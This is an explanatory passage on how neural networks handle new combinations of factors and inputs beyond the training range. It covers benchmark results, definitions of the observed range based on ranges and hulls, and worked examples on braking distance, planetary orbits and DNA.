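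The training data left out squares in the right half of the image in dSprites, pills in the blue and purple half of the colour range in Shapes3D, and cylinders in half of the vertical positions in MPI3D. The models drew familiar combinations well. When shown a square on the right, they typically drew the wrong shape, such as an ellipse, in the correct place. The latent values were also wrong. On dSprites and Shapes3D, the encoder shifted the values for unseen combinations towards those it had used for familiar ones. On MPI3D, the shift was smaller and the values were more scattered. Shape was affected more than position, size or colour.

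An experiment by Schott and colleagues also points to the encoder. They gave the small network that reads out the factors the true factors as input, so that it only had to copy them. It scored above 99 on every split, including extrapolation. With a good enough description of the image, the last step would have worked. (The test covers a change of sign in a coordinate, but not a curved or mixed one.)

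The decoder can fail just as badly on its own. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, removed the encoder and gave a decoder the exact position at which to draw a blurred white spot. The training positions formed a square ring, so they covered every horizontal and every vertical position but left out the middle. Given a position in the middle, the network drew several spots at once. The picture was roughly the sum of memorised images that shared either the requested horizontal position or the requested vertical one.

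The right rule is simple. A round Gaussian spot centred at (x, y) has brightness

exp(−[(i − x)² + (j − y)²]/2σ²) = exp(−(i − x)²/2σ²) · exp(−(j − y)²/2σ²)

at pixel (i, j), where σ is its width. This is a vertical stripe at x multiplied by a horizontal stripe at y. The network in effect added where it should have multiplied, as a learner does when it adds 5.5 m for the wet road at 20 m/s. Liang and colleagues traced the error through the layers. The two coordinates were separate at the input and became more mixed from one layer to the next. Changes to the architecture and the training objective, or a specially chosen set of training images, could force the network to draw each coordinate in pixel space, and it then combined them well from little data.

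This result seems to conflict with earlier work by Watters and colleagues, described in *Lost in Latent Space*. They also withheld circles from the middle of the image, but their model still generalised. One difference is that they used a spatial broadcast decoder. It gives every pixel the same latent values along with that pixel's coordinates, so a rule learned at the edge of the image also applies in the middle. An ordinary decoder may have to learn to draw the middle from pixels that were dark in every training image. The size of the gap may also matter, since Watters and colleagues withheld only the middle 30% of each axis.

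### Continuous and discrete outputs

More recent work has moved from small autoencoders to the kinds of model that produce realistic images and video. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these, changing one design choice at a time. Its simplest dataset has two shapes, two colours and two sizes, giving eight combinations. The models were trained on the large red circle and the three figures that differ from it in one factor: the large red triangle, the large blue circle and the small red circle. These four figures are enough to determine an additive rule. The hardest test is the small blue triangle, which differs from every training figure in at least two factors.

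The main comparison is between DiT and MaskGIT. DiT, a diffusion model, learns to remove noise from a continuous description of an image. MaskGIT describes each patch of the image by a code from a fixed list and learns to predict hidden codes. A separate classifier judged whether the generated image had the right shape, colour and size. The table also includes two models that generate the image piece by piece in a fixed order, one with continuous outputs and one with codes.

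| Model | Output | Seen in training | One factor away | Two factors away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | continuous | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| MaskGIT | discrete | 85.6% | 52.4% | 0.7% |
| Fixed order | continuous | 90.2% | 64.1% | 46.9% |
| Fixed order | discrete | 86.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |

DiT and MaskGIT differ in several ways, so the researchers tested models in between. Two of them hide patches, as MaskGIT does, but predict continuous values. The one that uses diffusion generalised well, and the one without diffusion already showed most of the improvement over MaskGIT. Neither hiding patches nor the absence of diffusion can therefore explain much of MaskGIT's failure. How the image was compressed before generation also made little difference, as long as the generator's own output was continuous. MaskGIT still failed on the small blue triangle when the researchers varied its depth, learning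 rate and training length.

Farid and colleagues also gave MaskGIT an additional, continuous objective, predicting some of its own internal values from others. This improved its results but did not close the gap. It also separated factors such as colour and shape inside the network. Disabling the neurons that handled colour now cut accuracy by 38 percentage points where colour varied and by 5 where shape varied. In the standard version, the drops were 18 and 15 points. They suspect that continuous objectives make it easier to keep factors apart during training, but they call this speculation.

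The advantage shrinks on less tidy data. In a test with photographs of faces, the nearest real image to each generated one had the requested combination of gender, hair colour and smile for 27% of DiT's images and 21% of MaskGIT's. In a test with driving videos, the training set showed left turns and straight driving by day, and right turns and straight driving by night. The new combinations were right turns by day and left turns by night. By the same kind of measure, the continuous model produced the intended combination in 47% and 43% of cases and the discrete model in 18% and 14%, compared with about 17% by chance.

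Networks with continuous outputs can still fail on new combinations. The decoder that drew several spots produced continuous pixel values, and Liang and colleagues cite a diffusion model that made the same mistake. The type of recombination probably explains part of the difference between the spot and DiT results. A small blue triangle uses parts of the image that other small or triangular figures have already covered, while a spot in the middle lights up pixels that stayed dark in training. The spot experiments also used convolutional networks, whereas DiT is a transformer.

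### More images or more combinations

The experiments offer little evidence that a network which fails on new combinations would improve with more training images of the same combinations. The composition split of MPI3D has close to 290,000 training images, about as many as the random split, on which the plain convolutional network scored 99.8. A larger network did not help either. On the composition split, a standard residual network scored 26.3 with 50 layers and 26.1 with 101.

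Pretraining on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, exposes a network to other images and other combinations. On MPI3D, it lowered the composition score of the 50-layer network from 26.3 to 23.8 but raised that of the 101-layer network from 26.1 to 37.0. Their extrapolation scores improved more, from 22.0 to 54.1 and from 20.7 to 41.6 respectively. On dSprites, pretraining lowered both networks' composition scores. Pretraining on ImageNet may help a network recognise objects without teaching it how the positions of the robot arm in MPI3D combine.

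The number of combinations withheld has a clearer effect. Montero and colleagues found that the same kind of model could cope with one missing combination but fail when a whole block was missing. *Lost in Latent Space* concludes that some reported successes came from tests that excluded too few examples. If only one combination is missing, a network can fill the gap by blending the combinations around it on the grid, without having learned how the factors combine.

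But Farid and colleagues got nearly perfect results after training DiT on only half of the combinations. DiT did this well because its labels gave the exact shape, hue and size of every training figure, so it did not have to discover what the factors were. When the researchers replaced the exact values with coarse ones, such as "red" instead of a hue, or left out each factor in a tenth of the cases, the results on new combinations became unreliable, even though the request at test time named every factor.

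A version with text descriptions shows the size of the effect.

| What DiT received in training | Seen in training | One factor away | Two factors away |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact factors | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| full text descriptions | 74.2% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| text with some factors missing | 76.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |

Part of the drop with text is a general loss of accuracy, since scores for familiar figures fell too. Missing factors, by contrast, barely changed the score for familiar figures but almost eliminated correct small blue triangles. With incomplete labels, a typical error was to draw the nearest familiar figure, such as a large red triangle instead of a large blue one.

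Varied data might matter so much outside the laboratory because captions on real photographs omit most of what the pictures show, so a model has to work out the remaining factors from the images. Farid and colleagues argue that it can do this only if the data are diverse enough for the factors to occur in overlapping combinations. They connect their finding with three 2025 studies on scale and diversity, by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, by Kempf and colleagues, and by Redhardt, Akram and Schug. If they are right, complete labels and a wide range of combinations can partly substitute for each other. The experiment with eight figures tests only the effect of more complete labels, because it changes the labels and keeps the set of combinations fixed.

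### What a failure shows when the data were good enough

One way to show that the training data were sufficient is to find another network that learns the right answer from them. The benchmark of Schott and colleagues contains such a case. In the original dSprites, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so identical pictures can have different correct angles. They repeated the experiment using only angles below 90 degrees, which removes this ambiguity. The composition split withholds some combinations of angle, horizontal position and vertical position from training.

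| Network | Random | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| fully connected | 98.1 | −8.8 |
| plain convolutional | 100.0 | 53.3 |
| densely connected convolutional (DenseNet) | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| convolutional with pixel coordinates (CoordConv) | 100.0 | 99.1 |

All four networks were trained on the same images and labels, and all learned the familiar combinations. A rule that fits the data and also works for the new combinations was therefore available. The fully connected network learned a different rule, which fits the training images about as well but did worse than guessing the average outside them. Its failure comes from its inductive bias, not from a gap in the data. The bias that helped CoordConv is easy to identify because it receives each pixel's position as an additional input.

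The same reasoning applies to MaskGIT. Its four training figures determine the other four if shape, colour and size contribute separately to the picture. DiT, trained on the same figures, drew the other four correctly. Such a failure also does not show that the network could never represent the right rule. MaskGIT improved with an additional training objective, and Liang and colleagues' decoder learned to place its spot when they changed how it was trained.

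The evidence that the training images were enough is weaker for MPI3D, because no method scored above 49 on its composition split. CoordConv, which did very well on dSprites, reached only 27.7. To succeed, a learner would have to know or discover how the two axes together move the object across the picture and which parts of it they hide. The images may be enough for this, since each position of the arm appears in training and the physics of the arm does not change. Until a network succeeds with the same images, it is unclear whether the low scores reflect a poor choice of rule, missing information in the training set, or both.

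## What counts as outside the observed range

The fastest speed in the braking training data is 20 m/s, so a dry road at 40 m/s is outside the observed range. With a single feature, the observed range runs from the smallest training value to the largest. With several features, researchers draw the boundary in different places, so the same new case can be inside one boundary and outside another.

The braking data show this. Let the first coordinate be 0 for 10 m/s and 1 for 20 m/s, and the second be 0 for a dry road and 1 for a wet one. The training points are then (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the wet road at 20 m/s is (1, 1).

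### Four boundaries around three points

- The *range* of each feature runs from its smallest training value to its largest. Here the two ranges together form a square.
- The *joint support* is the training support, here just the three points.
- The *convex hull* contains every weighted average of the training points, with weights that add up to 1 and are never negative. Here it is the triangle with the three points as corners.
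- The *affine hull* also allows negative weights, as long as they add up to 1. Here it is the whole plane.

| New point | Inside both ranges | In the support | In the convex hull | In the affine hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| (1, 1) | yes | no | no | yes |
| (2, 0) | no | no | no | yes |

The point (1, 1) is outside the triangle because the coordinates of any point in the triangle add up to at most 1. Reaching it takes a negative weight:

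(1, 1) = −1 · (0, 0) + 1 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1).

The wet road at 20 m/s is a recombination if extrapolation means leaving the range of some factor, but an extrapolation if it means leaving the convex hull, as it does in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) combines both ideas in the last term of its title. Its example is a set of pictures in which two balls appear at various heights but are never both high, and the "Cartesian product" is the full grid of heights. *Learning to Extrapolate* calls such a case "out-of-combination" and treats it as a special type of out-of-support case.

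The useful boundary depends on what we assume about the rule. Without any assumption, the data determine the target only on the support. If the target is a linear function of the features, the data determine it on the whole affine hull of the support. Applying the weights −1, 1 and 1 to the three unrounded braking distances gives the additive prediction of 34.6 m. For pictures that are sums of one picture per object, the useful boundary is the box formed by the ranges. Lachapelle and colleagues prove, under some further conditions, that a model with this additive form can generate every combination in the box if it reconstructs the training pictures exactly.

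The convex hull matters when measurements are noisy. Suppose the rule is linear and each training measurement has an independent error with variance s². A prediction inside the triangle has variance of at most s², because it is a weighted average of the three measurements. The prediction at (1, 1) has variance 3s², because it adds two of the measurements and subtracts the third, so all three error variances add up.

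A point can be inside the hull even if the data don't support a prediction there. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the middle of the square ring was inside the hull of the training positions, but the network failed there. *Everything all at once* (2025), which studies exposure to mixtures of pesticides, also warns that parts of a hull may contain little or no data.

Counting every point outside the convex hull of the training data as outside the observed range can also be too strict. Suppose ten factors are all 0 in a reference case, and each other training case raises just one of them to 1. The hull then fills only 1/10!, or one part in 3,628,800, of the box formed by the factors' ranges.

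*Everything all at once* adopts a measure by Antonelli and Zigler that replaces the yes-or-no test with a proportion. It applies to studies of what would happen if someone's exposure changed. The measure divides the distance from the new point to the hull by the distance between the old and new points. For a move from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the point of the triangle nearest to (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), so the proportion is 0.71. Antonelli and Zigler count anything under 0.1 as minimal extrapolation.

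Another difference is that the support is a property of the distribution, while the hull is a property of the particular sample. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) defines an extrapolation point as one outside the support, but adds that the range of the sample also matters in practice. In regions where the sample has few points, even inside the support, methods that assume no particular formula have little data to work from.

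### Nearly every new image is outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training data and argue that it almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions.

A case is outside the hull if some weighted mix of its features falls outside the range of that mix in the training data. With a million training cases, a new case from the same distribution has about a two in a million chance of falling outside the training range of a given feature. With 100 features, its chance of falling outside at least one of the 100 ranges is at most one in 5,000. But there are infinitely many weighted mixes of 100 features, and a new case is almost certain to fall outside the training range of at least one of them.

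For points spread evenly through a ball, Balestriero and colleagues put the threshold at about

N = 2^(d/2) / d

training points, where d is the number of dimensions. As d grows, a new point should almost certainly be inside the hull if N is above the threshold, and outside if N is below it. At d = 100 the threshold is 2^50/100, or about 10^13, roughly ten million times the number of training images they took from ImageNet.

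This formula greatly understates the number of points needed. It is close to the threshold for at least one of the N training points falling inside the hull of the others, which happens at a much smaller N because any of the N points could be the one inside. For a single new point, *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) shows that the chance of being inside approaches e^(−x) when N grows like (d/2x)^(d/2). The chance is one half when x = 0.69, which at d = 100 gives about 72^50, or 10^93 points. This figure is rough because the formula is exact only in the limit, but the correction strengthens the argument that new points fall outside.

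Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images from ImageNet. They described each image by 512 numbers, picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random, and counted how many test images were inside the hull of the training images. The numbers came from the image-recognition network ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, from the same network with random weights, or from a random linear mixture of the pixels.

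| Source of the 512 numbers | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained ResNet-18 | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| untrained ResNet-18 | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| random mixture of pixels | 81% | 48% | 22% |

With all 512 dimensions, almost no test image would be inside the observed range. The trained and untrained networks also give nearly the same percentages, although only the trained one has learned to recognise objects.

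Balestriero and colleagues conclude from such results that models now in use are extrapolating. They argue that being outside the hull does not indicate poor performance, since these models often perform very well, and they call for geometric definitions that match performance better. Their inference is sound for the hull, because nearly every case falls outside it and so it cannot separate a model's successes from its failures. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) notes that a hull test is hard to use in practice because, in many dimensions, it classifies most points as out-of-distribution.

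The result discredits defining the observed range as the convex hull of the training pixels, but the range can still be defined on a relevant factor. In the benchmark of Schott and colleagues, the plain convolutional network did far worse on the extrapolation split of Shapes3D than on the random split. The range of the factors can explain this difference, but the hull can't, because nearly all the images in both tests were probably outside the hull.

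ImageNet's test images are meant to come from the same distribution as its training images, so they are inside the support even when they are outside the hull. Šola and colleagues describe work that takes the hull argument as a reason to develop methods for prediction outside the support. That step needs a separate argument, because a case outside the hull of a sample can still be inside the support.

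Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that 128 or 512 numbers may be more than the description needs. He trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, then used an autoencoder to compress the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classification accuracy, and at that size almost all test images were inside the hull.

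With sixteen numbers, only about half of the images were inside the hull, so he could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training image as predictors of error. Distance was the more reliable predictor. Images close to a training image were likely to be classified correctly even if they were outside the hull, and images far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified even if they were inside it.

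The comparison of predictors is the more convincing part of this reply, because compression can move a point inside the hull of the others when it was originally outside. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions by eight common methods. Many corners then appeared among the others in the resulting pictures. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that the compressed numbers keep what the classifier needs, but not that they keep the original geometry.

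### Directions in which the data never varied

Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, uses both hulls to divide predictions into three kinds. Interpolation is prediction inside the convex hull, and extrapolation is prediction outside it but inside the affine hull. *Hyperpolation* is prediction outside both, along a direction in which the training data never varied. Suppose the braking record had a third coordinate for tyre wear, which was 0 in all three measurements. A worn tyre would then be outside the affine hull, because any weighted sum of three zeros is 0.

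Hyperpolation can also occur when every feature value is familiar. If we code the red circles as (0, 0) and the blue squares as (1, 1), their affine hull is the diagonal line through these two points. A red square, at (0, 1), is off that line. Colour and shape both varied in training, but the difference between their codes was always zero. The red square is therefore a recombination by the definitions based on ranges, but a hyperpolation by Ord's.

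The same holds for the wage tables if each worker and each firm has its own on-off feature. In the connected table, Worker C at Firm 1 is in the affine hull, and the weights give the missing wage as 28 − 30 + 26 − 23 + 20 = 21. In the disconnected table, no such weights exist for that pair, so an additive rule cannot determine the wage.

The points can also be whole datasets. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one photo collection stand on grass, and 90% in another. Mixing the collections can give any share from 80% to 90%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* allows negative weights too, so a weight of 2 on the first collection and −1 on the second gives 70%. Some choices of weights imply negative probabilities, which no real collection could have. The paper's method pushes a model towards equal average error on all the training collections, so that its error should change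 less if the differences between them grow. If every cow in both collections stood on grass, no choice of weights would produce a collection with cows on a beach.

Ord argues that useful hyperpolation is nevertheless possible. In his main example, scientists observe a target along a line and find that it follows

f(x) = cos √(x² + 400).

They want to know its value elsewhere in the plane. If they notice that 400 is 20² and that their line lies at y = −20, they can replace the constant with y²:

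f(x, y) = cos √(x² + y²) = cos r,

where r is the distance from the origin. The curve is then a slice through a circular ripple, like the one a stone makes in a pond.

The point (0, −25) is 5 units off the line and 25 units from the origin, so the ripple rule predicts cos 25 = 0.99 there. The scientists have already observed this value at (15, −20), which is also 25 units from the origin. The line passes through every radius from 20 upwards, so under this rule any point at least that far out has the same value as some observed point. Predicting the value at (0, −10) also requires the rule to hold at a radius shorter than any on the line.

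Other surfaces also fit the line exactly. The curve could stay the same for every y, which would give 0.41 at (0, −25). The ripple could also be centred at (0, −40), the origin's reflection across the line, which would give −0.76. Ord prefers the ripple around the origin because its formula needs no extra constant.

Infinitely many surfaces contain any given slice, so the higher-dimensional rule has to be simpler than the slice to be identifiable. Few surfaces that simple would fit the data. If the true surface were more complicated than the slice, many others of the same complexity would fit equally well, and there would be no reason to prefer the true one. Ord conjectures that the ripple is the best answer, apart from its mirror image, but a proof would need a full theory of mathematical simplicity.

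He also suggests that the line provides evidence for circular symmetry because it crosses many radii and angles. This evidence is weak because each value of r occurs on the line only at x and −x, so any curve that is symmetrical about x = 0 can be written there as a function of r alone. The case for the ripple therefore depends mostly on how simple that function is, and on whether simple functions of distance are common in the world.

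Prior experience can guide hyperpolation, as simplicity can. A photograph contains no variation in time, so predicting the next few seconds of the scene is hyperpolation. Ord points out that image-to-video models do this well because they have trained on many videos. Their training data already includes the variation in time that the photograph lacks.

### The same case in other coordinates

All of these boundaries depend on the coordinates used to describe a case. Suppose that (1, 1) means one unit each of two drugs, and that the training data contain only patients who took neither drug or one unit of one of them. Each dose in the new case is within its training range. If we instead describe the same patients by the total dose and the difference between the doses, the training totals are 0 and 1, so the new total of 2 is out of range. If both drugs damage the liver in the same way, the total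 is what matters. Replacing two features with their sum and difference can change which cases are inside the ranges, but it doesn't change which cases are inside either hull.

*Learning to Extrapolate* changes coordinates in the opposite direction, to turn an extrapolation into a recombination. It describes each new case by a training case, called the anchor, and the difference from it. Suppose that the braking data included every speed from 10 to 20 m/s. A speed of 30 m/s would be new, but it is an anchor of 20 plus a difference of 10, and both occur in training. The method assumes that the target is a sum of products, each multiplying a function of the anchor a by a function of the difference Δ. Squared speed has this form, since

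(a + Δ)² = a² + 2aΔ + Δ².

Its theorem also requires training to cover enough pairs of anchors and differences. The method can't reach 40 m/s, because even from an anchor of 20 m/s the difference would be 20 m/s, and the largest difference in training is 10 m/s.

A nonlinear change of coordinates can also change which points are inside the convex hull. In an example from Bonnasse-Gahot, two neurons respond to a position on a line, each most strongly near its own preferred position. On the line, every test position between two training positions is inside their hull. When one neuron's activity is plotted against the other's, those test positions lie on a curve between the two training points. The hull is the straight segment joining those two points, so the test positions are now outside it.

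A change of coordinates can bring an angle from outside the observed range back into it. Suppose a sensor records how far a bicycle wheel has turned, and the training data cover one full turn, from 0° to 360°. A reading of 1,090° is far beyond this range, but it equals three full turns plus 10°, so its sine and cosine are 0.17 and 0.98, the same as for 10°. The height of the tyre valve is also the same at both angles, so predicting it requires no extrapolation. Predicting how far the bicycle has travelled becomes a problem of missing information, because the sine and cosine don't include the number of turns.

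A logarithm can't do this because it preserves order. A value above the training maximum stays above it, and only its distance from the maximum changes. The table shows how far 40 m/s is beyond the two dry training speeds on three scales, measured in widths of the training range. The last column gives the result of extending a straight line through the two dry measurements, with braking distance left in metres.

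| Scale for speed | Training range | Value at 40 m/s | Widths beyond the range | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log v | 2.30 to 3.00 | 3.69 | 1 | 51.0 m |
| v | 10 to 20 | 40 | 2 | 72.8 m |
| v² | 100 to 400 | 1,600 | 4 | 116.5 m |

The correct distance is 116.5 m. The prediction is most accurate on the v² scale, even though the new speed is furthest from the training data there, because the braking law is a straight line on that scale and a curve on the other two.

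## What justifies a prediction beyond the observed range

The braking data stop at 20 m/s, so a prediction for a dry road at 40 m/s depends on how the fitted rule continues above that speed. The measurements alone can't determine how it should continue, because rules with nearly the same predictions up to 20 m/s can give very different ones at higher speeds.

### Rules that agree in the window and diverge outside it

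The *training window* is the range of inputs that the training data cover. Aguilar and colleagues compare two rules on the window from −π to π. One is the sine function and the other is its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial,

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!.

The sine and the polynomial never differ by more than 0.007 within the observed range, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 796. Assuming that the true rule is smooth doesn't help choose between them, because both are smooth. Smoothness limits how much a rule can change near an observed point, which is enough to fill a small gap between observations but not to extend the rule far beyond them.

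Measurement error makes the choice harder. Suppose an engineer knows that one of two rules is true and has n measurements from the window to choose between them. The errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the root-mean-square gap between the rules in the window is at most ε. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no method of choosing can do well under both rules. Under at least one of them, its chance of picking correctly is at most

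Φ(t/2), where t = √n · ε/σ,

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The proof bounds the average of a method's success rates under the two rules, because the worse rate can't exceed that average. For given inputs, each rule predicts a list of n values, and the method with the highest average success rate picks the rule whose list is closer to the measurements. If the lists are a distance S apart, this method succeeds with probability Φ(S/2σ), because it fails only when the errors push the measurements more than halfway towards the wrong list. Over random inputs, S² averages at most nε². Since Φ(S/2σ) is a concave function of S², its average is at most Φ(ε√n/2σ).

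If two braking rules differ by 1 cm within the observed range, and each of 100 test stops has an error of about 50 cm, then t = 10 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.2. The chance of picking the right rule is then at most Φ(0.1), or about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. With 10,000 stops the limit rises to 84%, and it takes about 27,000 to reach 95%.

The bound is uninformative when t is large, because Φ(t/2) is then close to 1. t is large in several of the paper's own experiments. One compares x² with 4^(x−1) between 1 and 2, using 150 measurements with σ = 0.2. The gap ε is about 0.19, so t is about 11 and a good test would almost never confuse the two. The sine experiment has no noise, so the bound is uninformative there too.

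This doesn't remove the problem, because the bound covers a choice between two known rules and a learner has many more to choose from. Another of the paper's experiments used five-fold cross-validation, which scores each candidate on held-out parts of the window, to choose among four ways of fitting a sine. It chose correctly in 244 of 300 trials and picked a polynomial in the other 56, although the noise was small. Measurements from just past the window would have helped, but more from inside it may not. If two rules agree exactly in the window, then ε = 0 and the limit is 50% however many measurements are taken there. For example, the braking formula v²/(2μg) could agree exactly up to 30 m/s with a rule that rises faster above that speed because hot rubber loses its grip.

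### The dry road at 40 m/s

A straight line through the two dry measurements gave 72.8 m at 40 m/s, which is 43.7 m too short.

With logarithms of both speed and distance, a straight line gives the right answer. It assumes a power law d = a·v^β, which is the same as

log d = log a + β log v.

Doubling the speed from 10 to 20 m/s quadrupled the distance, so β = log 4/log 2 = 2. Doubling it again to 40 m/s quadruples the distance to 4 × 29.12 = 116.5 m. Predictions made this way are exact at every speed for which the power law holds.

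The two measurements are no evidence for the power law, since some power law passes through any two points with positive coordinates. An exponential curve also fits both measurements. We get it by taking the logarithm of the distance but not of the speed and drawing a straight line through the two points. This curve quadruples the distance for every extra 10 m/s and gives 466.0 m.

The reason to prefer the power law is the braking formula from physics. Someone who doesn't know the formula could still find the exponent from the units. If the distance depends only on speed, gravity and a friction coefficient without units, it must be proportional to v²/g, because no other combination of speed and gravity has units of length. This argument fails if something else matters, such as air resistance or tyre temperature, but an engineer can investigate those possibilities without testing at 40 m/s.

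Aguilar and colleagues in effect tested models on this braking problem. If x is the speed in units of 10 m/s and y is the distance in units of 7.28 m, the dry-road law is y = x², and the exponential alternative is y = 4^(x−1). They trained several models on noisy values of x² for x between 1 and 2, then tested them for x between 2 and 10. The error is the average absolute error as a percentage of the average true value, so a model that always predicts zero would score 100%.

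| Model trained on x² | Error in the window | Error beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| straight line, logarithms of x and y | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| straight line, logarithm of y only | 3.2% | over 9,999% |
| neural network, no logarithms | 1.2% | 85.1% |
| neural network, logarithms of x and y | 1.4% | 83.3% |

The neural network without logarithms fitted the observed range almost as well as the best model. When the data came from the exponential instead, the straight line fitted to the logarithms of both variables failed, with an error of 99.8%. The line that used only the logarithm of y did best, with an error of 12.8%. Neither choice of scale is better in general.

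### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of them therefore computes a function made of straight pieces, and training places the bends between the pieces to fit the data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² between −3 and 3 with networks that could bend in at most twelve places. Going from 5 to 150 training points raised the number of useful bends only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052 because the bends were better placed. Past the last training point, there are no data to determine where another bend should go, so the last piece continues in a straight line.

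Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that the slope of a two-layer ReLU network's output approaches a constant along any ray from the origin. The difference between the slope and that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitely small steps. In their experiments, networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way, and straight lines fitted the predictions just outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

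Suppose a ReLU network learned the braking problem from thousands of dry stops between 10 and 20 m/s. Its last linear piece would have roughly the slope of the true curve at 20 m/s, 2.91 m for each extra metre per second, so it would predict about 87.4 m at 40 m/s. This is better than the 72.8 m predicted from two measurements, but more data from the same range would not bring the prediction any closer to the true distance of 116.5 m.

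A straight continuation works for any target that is straight along rays from the origin. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the networks extrapolated linear functions well and, with suitable settings, the sum of the absolute values of the inputs. They failed on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. The failure on square roots shows that a network can fail to extrapolate a function even when the function grows slowly.

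The theorem for linear targets requires the training distribution to include points in every direction from the origin. Ordinary linear regression needs only enough points to determine its coefficients, because it always fits a linear function. A network's slope can change, so it may fit a linear target perfectly for positive inputs and continue with a different slope for negative ones. In experiments, the network's errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive in training, or one never varied.

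Networks with other types of unit extrapolate differently. Rocha and colleagues also trained networks with two smoother types of unit on x² between −3 and 3. With sigmoid units, which level off on both sides, the output flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Networks of GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU common in language models, followed the parabola best up to 6. Farther out, their output also grew in a straight line, reaching only about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. According to Xu and colleagues, networks extrapolate well when their units resemble the target function. With units that square their input, two-layer networks extrapolated a quadratic function, but four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

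These results are for networks with few inputs and an unbounded output. Rocha and colleagues cite work by Kang and others on image and text models. As the inputs became less like the training data, the models' outputs tended towards a constant close to the best single guess for that data.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear steps of a calculation should be built into the architecture or the features, so that the network has only linear steps to learn. For example, the length of the shortest route to a town can be found by adding the distance to each neighbouring town and the length of the road from there, then taking the smallest total. If the architecture takes the minimum, the network has to learn only the addition, which it can extend to longer roads. Such networks predicted shortest paths well on graphs larger than any in training.

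### Changing only the features

Aguilar and colleagues tested how much the input features matter by training the same network twice on the sine function between −π and π. One version received x, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3% within the training range. Between π and 3π, the version given x had an error of 155.9%, worse than always answering zero, while the error of the version given sin x and cos x stayed at 0.3%.

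The second network had an easy task because one of its inputs was the answer. The two features would also work for a sine wave of any height and starting point with the same period, because any such wave is a weighted sum of sin x and cos x. But somebody had to know that the target repeats and what its period is. When the target followed the Taylor polynomial outside the window, the models with sine features had errors of 99.8%.

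Pretrained models depend on the same kind of assumption. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, had an error of 226.2% when given x and 0.1% when given the sine and cosine, with no change to its weights. TimesFM, a pretrained model for time series, did fairly well from the raw values, with an error of 8.9%. Its training data probably included many repeating series. TimesFM also wrongly continued the Taylor polynomial as a wave.

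The experiment with planets uses real data. By Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's orbital period T is proportional to the cube of its distance a from the star, divided by the star's mass M:

log T = constant + 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M.

The training data were 1,881 planets that orbit their stars at less than half the distance between the Earth and the Sun. The 481 test planets orbit beyond that limit, at up to forty times the distance.

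| Model | Error on near planets | Error on far planets |
|---|---|---|
| straight-line fit, logarithms of a and M | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| straight-line fit, logarithm of a only | 7.6% | 14.1% |
| straight-line fit, logarithm of M only | 83.1% | over 9,999% |
| straight-line fit, neither logarithm | 26.0% | 63.1% |
| neural network, logarithms of a and M | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| neural network, neither logarithm | 6.9% | 79.0% |

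The best fit recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493. Astronomers often use this law to calculate a planet's distance from its period, so the fit is weaker evidence of discovery than it seems. The table still fairly compares how the models extrapolate the law.

For DNA, the features came from biology. Cells read the coding parts of DNA in groups of three letters, almost always with the same code, so coding DNA has a pattern that repeats every three letters and few "stop" groups in the frame that the cell reads. Aguilar and colleagues tested a small transformer, trained to recognise coding DNA in baker's yeast, on five other organisms. The organisms differ in how much of their DNA consists of the letters G and C. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

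| Organism | Share of G and C | Standard transformer | With biological features |
|---|---|---|---|
| baker's yeast (held-out DNA) | 38% | 0.745 | 0.962 |
| fission yeast | 36% | 0.823 | 0.953 |
| *B. subtilis* | 44% | 0.667 | 0.926 |
| *E. coli* | 50% | 0.599 | 0.839 |
| malaria parasite | 19% | 0.606 | 0.960 |
| tuberculosis bacterium | 65% | 0.459 | 0.750 |

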